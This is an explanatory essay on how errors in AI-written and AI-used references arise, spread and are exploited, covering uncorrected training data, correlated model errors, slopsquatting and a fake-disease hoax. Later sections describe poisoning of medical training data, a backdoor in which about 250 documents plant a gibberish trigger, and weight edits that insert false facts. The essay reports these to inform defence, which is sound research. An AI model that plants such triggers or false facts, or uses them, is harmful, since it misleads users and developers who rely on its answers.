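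The reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that machine checking can replace part of the reading. In July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines of code. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's definitions, that it matched his colleague's claim, and that Lean accepted the proof. If checking a formal statement took an hour on average, one person could check all 300 of OpenAI's formalized results in about eight weeks.

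For work without a formal proof, a filter such as OSVerify can reduce the reading. Nie, Ye and colleagues measure its value by the number of candidate solutions an expert must read to find one correct one. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, the filter rejects a share r of the wrong ones, and it also mistakenly rejects a share m of the correct ones, this number is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m)).

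The table applies the formula to their results with the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems, assuming that 5 percent of candidates are correct and that each filter mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the correct ones.

| Filter | Wrong solutions rejected | Solutions an expert reads per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Majority vote of AI judges | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
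| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 |

OSVerify cuts the expert's work by half or slightly more, but the expert still reads more than seven wrong solutions for every correct one. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, so a current one should do better. But they chose the filters' thresholds using problems whose answers they knew, so a filter might reject more correct solutions than intended on new problems.

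Neither kind of checking replaces the understanding that comes from reading a proof. Li and colleagues mention an open letter from September 2026 in which 25 Fields medallists argued that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. Buzzard confirmed in five minutes that the counterexample was right, without having to learn why it worked. That is a sensible use of an expert's time, but if other mathematicians do the same, the written versions of AI proofs will have even fewer careful readers, and mistakes like the one Sienicki and Sienicki found will take longer to find.

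## How errors in AI-written references spread and get exploited

A mistake in a text that AI systems use as a source can do more harm than one in a proof that nobody reads. It can pass into the systems' answers and into other texts, and keep spreading after somebody corrects the original.

### From a corrected source to a model

When the EU finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum stating how the text should read, but leaves the original publication unchanged. A model trained on the original will learn the mistake unless its training data also includes the correction. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether training data included these corrections.

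Of the 2,082 corrected passages that Gracia could test in a public collection of EU law used for training, 1,989 (95.5 percent) still appeared in their uncorrected form. In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. For example, the French version of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, when the correct period was two years. A large collection of scientific papers included about 12,200 that had been retracted, and it did not mention the retraction for roughly 79 percent of them.

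Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrected errors, without giving them any documents. More than half of the 295 answers gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that gave one of them, 57 (45 percent) gave the erroneous version. Only one answer stated that the model did not know.

The models did no better when they were given both passages side by side, choosing the corrected one 53 percent of the time. But when each passage had a date and a label showing which one was the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time. They evidently lacked information about which text applied, and could use it when it was provided. Dataset builders could add such labels with little effort, because the EU, the journals' database of retractions and the publisher of Internet standards already provide the links. Nobody has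 tested whether labels in training data work as well as labels in a question.

Gracia did not show that the wrong answers came from these datasets. A legal model trained on the uncorrected laws favored the erroneous versions no more often than the general model it was built from. Most of the wrong answers also concerned changes of scope, the errors whose seriousness is most debatable. A single AI model did nearly all of the reading and judging.

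### Retracted papers in AI answers

A chatbot that discusses a retracted paper should mention the retraction. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or otherwise discredited. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and ChatGPT gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores.

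ChatGPT was not asked directly about the retractions, so it may have known about them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three openly available models about 161 of the papers. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models answered that the journal had not retracted the paper. This should have been an easy test, because the papers were famous and the models' training data ran to at least nine months after the last retraction. Even when a model recognized a retraction, it usually got the reason partly or completely wrong. When Thelwall gave the models the full text of papers that were still in good standing, only about 0.1 percent of their usable answers called one retracted.

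Those three models had no web access, so they could not look up a paper's status, but web access alone does not solve the problem. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that researchers asked 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, to find the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different results when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

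### AI systems that cite AI-written text

Once an AI-written article is online, other AI systems can use it as a source. The marketing firm Ahrefs found Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2 percent, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. By March 2026, Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

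Grokipedia's share of citations is small, but they seem concentrated on subjects where readers are least likely to notice a mistake. Dataconomy describes a test by the *Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. The model cited it on more obscure topics, but not on those where the press had widely reported Grokipedia's inaccuracies, such as HIV/AIDS. One citation was for claims about the historian Richard Evans that the *Guardian* had already debunked.

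Most of these figures count citations, not errors, and many of the cited articles may be accurate. Individual cases show how an error can spread. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, recounts that Grokipedia's original article about her claimed her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She writes that the claim was fabricated and had already humiliated a journalist. Grokipedia had taken it from a political commentator.

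Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and in its first months a typical suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. But DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after late April 2026 on any of the 34,519 pages they examined. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. The article on SpaceX still did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June, although several readers had pointed out the omission. Any AI system that consulted Grokipedia during those months was using text that was no longer being updated.

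*When Generated Information Returns* (Yi Liu, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when models write from each other's articles. Four models wrote short news articles about twelve facts, each from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material. In one version of the experiment, the later writers also received the previous round's articles, while in the other they received the same amount of outside material instead.

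By the fifth round, reusing articles had made the complete false claim 7.29 percentage points more common but explicit endorsement of it 8.33 points less common. Both can happen because a writer can repeat a false claim without endorsing it. Suppose a briefing took place in Washington, and an article reports that some accounts place it in Washington and others in Houston. The article doesn't endorse the false location, but the next writer can still repeat it. A fact-checker who counted only endorsed falsehoods would conclude that the articles were improving.

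Removing the false details from the earlier articles made little difference, probably because the models' other material still contained them. In that material, six of the eight items that every writer received throughout gave the false account, and two gave the correct one. The experiment therefore shows how an error can change as it circulates, but not how often errors prevail over correct accounts on the ordinary web.

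### Different models, the same mistakes

A careful user might check one model's answer by asking another. This works well if the two models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built them.

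The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

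Voting always fails when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together was only 2.3 percent. Pairwise comparisons can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the answer key might be wrong for a few of them, which would also make every model seem to fail.

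### What agreement among models is worth

Shared errors quickly remove the benefit of asking more models. Suppose several models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. Their errors might all be unrelated, or half of each model's errors might come from a mistaken source that all of them learned from, with the rest unrelated.

| Models asked | Chance that all are wrong, unrelated errors | Chance that all are wrong, half of errors shared |
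|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 9 | one in a billion | 5.0% |

When models share half of their errors, asking a second model roughly halves the risk, and asking more barely reduces it further. On the shared errors, the models will give the same wrong answer, so the user sees complete agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a real panel contains. Nine models from seven families had to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a standard formula puts the number of independent votes among k models at

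k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were all wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

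Kohli's test counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. People's answers are not independent either, but Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

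Thelwall's results on retracted papers show the same weakness. A majority vote of his three models would have identified 23 of the 161 retractions, fewer than the 29 that the best model identified alone. For 125 of the papers, all three models incorrectly answered that no retraction had occurred. In Gracia's test, all five models gave the same version of the law on nine questions, and on three of those it was the erroneous version.

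Agreement between two checks is better evidence if they work differently. Looking up a paper in a retraction database, running a calculation or formalizing a proof can expose an error that every model has learned.

### Insecure code from tutorials and forums

Opponents could exploit errors in reference material long before AI wrote any of it. Programmers often copy short pieces of code from tutorials and Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions. Two studies from 2017 examined what happens when that code is insecure.

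In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code that matched examples on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4 percent of the apps, and 97.9 percent of those, about 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure example. Matching code does not prove that an app's developer copied it from Stack Overflow, and not every insecure example gives an attacker a practical way in.

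In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues took flawed code from popular web tutorials and searched 64,415 public PHP projects for similar code. They found 117 vulnerabilities, which is few for so many projects, but the search needed only one ordinary computer. Anyone who notices a flaw in a popular tutorial also learns what to look for in other people's programs.

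AI models that write code have learned from much of the same material. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for tasks where security mattered. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made components that developers download by name from a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is harmless at first, because the installation fails. But if a criminal registers the invented name and publishes malicious code under it, the next developer who follows the same advice will install that code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python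 Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the standard measurement of how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions (the question count is from *PackMonitor*, 2026). On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

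An attacker benefits only if a model invents the same name again for somebody else. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43 percent of the names came up every time. Anyone who asks the same model can find a name that it regularly invents, which makes these names easier to predict than one developer's random typing error.

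In an earlier demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty, harmless package under one such name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and a public Alibaba project included it in its installation instructions. The invented name had spread from a model to a document that people wrote, or at least published, and from there to other users.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the earlier prompts on models from 2026. These newer models seem to do better, but they have not eliminated the problem.

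Checking that a package exists before installing it fails as a defence once an attacker has registered the name, and it misses existing packages that the model has confused with better-known ones. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the packages they flagged as invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. To catch these, they trained a second check based on a package's name and its registry record. With both checks, 76 percent of runs produced code free of invented packages.

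PackMonitor intervenes while the model is still writing and aims to prevent invented package names altogether. Companies can also restrict installation to a list of reviewed packages. This is probably the safest option because it does not depend on the model being right, but the list takes work to maintain.

### False text in training data

An opponent can also plant false statements in the text a model learns from, which security researchers call *poisoning* the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this for medicine in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced a small part of a widely used collection of text with medical misinformation, then trained models on it from scratch. Replacing 0.001 percent of the text with false material about vaccines increased harmful answers by 4.8 percent.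 The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The check can't help with statements the database doesn't cover, and it inherits any errors in the database.

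*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The number of malicious documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest model learned from far more clean text than the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

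The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever they encountered a particular phrase. An unusual phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing there contradicts the malicious documents, whereas a huge number of accurate texts contradict a false claim about vaccines. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about a familiar subject. The models were also small by current standards.

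An attacker who can alter a finished model can insert false facts without touching its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights was enough to insert a false medical fact without changing its performance on other medical tasks. The researchers confirmed this with 1,025 false facts. Users can reduce this risk by getting models only from sources they trust and checking that the files are unaltered.

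### An invented disease

False text has the least competition when its subject doesn't exist. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. They put two fake studies about it on a preprint server, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

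Popular chatbots then began telling people with sore, itchy eyes that they might have bixonimania, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian Magazine cites the case as an example of AI systems accepting "painfully obvious" nonsense. The chatbots may have learned about the disease in training or found the studies through a web search. The defence depends on which it was, because a search engine can drop a page within days, but a trained model keeps what it learned until somebody retrains or adjusts it.

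The error also got into the scientific literature. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The preprint server has removed both studies.

Bixonimania was an experiment, and nobody seems to have made money from it. But a seller of worthless eye drops could have run the same hoax for profit and would not have announced it afterwards. In all of these cases, either people supplied the false text or the model made an ordinary mistake, but a model could also plant errors in a reference deliberately.

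### AI-written and human references compared

Researchers have measured some of the relevant properties of AI-written and human references, but rarely in a way that allows a direct comparison.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Evidence for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Grokipedia: over 6 million articles in its first ten months | English Wikipedia: about 7 million in 25 years | Good |
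| Error rate | Counts for proofs, news answers and citations | Counts for mathematics papers and encyclopedias | Weak: different subjects and standards |
| Independence of errors | Nine models worth about 2 votes | Ten people worth about 4 to 6 | Moderate: one kind of task |
| Speed of correction | Grokipedia: about 3 minutes per suggestion, then none for months | Wikipedia: median of 3.68 years for citations of retracted papers | Weak: different things measured |
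| Ease of search by an opponent | 43 percent of the invented package names retested came up every time | Flawed tutorials led to 117 vulnerabilities | Almost none |

The clearest difference between AI-written and human-written references is volume. Nobody can say which kind is more accurate overall without a new blind comparison like *Nature*'s in 2005.

Independence is harder to judge for whole references than for test questions. A study compared nearly 18,000 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts, and Trinity College Dublin, whose researchers worked on it, reports that many of the pairs closely resembled each other. As with human references that copy from each other, agreement between such articles does not independently confirm what they say.

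The two figures for speed of correction are especially misleading side by side, because Grokipedia's three minutes covers only the decision on a correction that a reader had already proposed, while Wikipedia's 3.68 years includes the time until anyone noticed the problem. A company that controls an AI-written encyclopedia can correct every article at once, but it can also stop correcting them altogether, which on Wikipedia would require thousands of editors to stop at the same time. Errors inside a model may last longer still. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of an open model that confidently repeats a scientific claim after the claim has been corrected.

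AI-written references may differ most from human ones in how opponents can search them for errors, but this is also the difference with the least evidence. Someone looking for errors in a printed handbook has to read it, whereas an attacker can automatically ask a popular model thousands of questions and learn what it will probably tell other users. Defenders can ask the same questions, and the company behind the model can fix the errors they find for everyone. Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from this kind of automated search.
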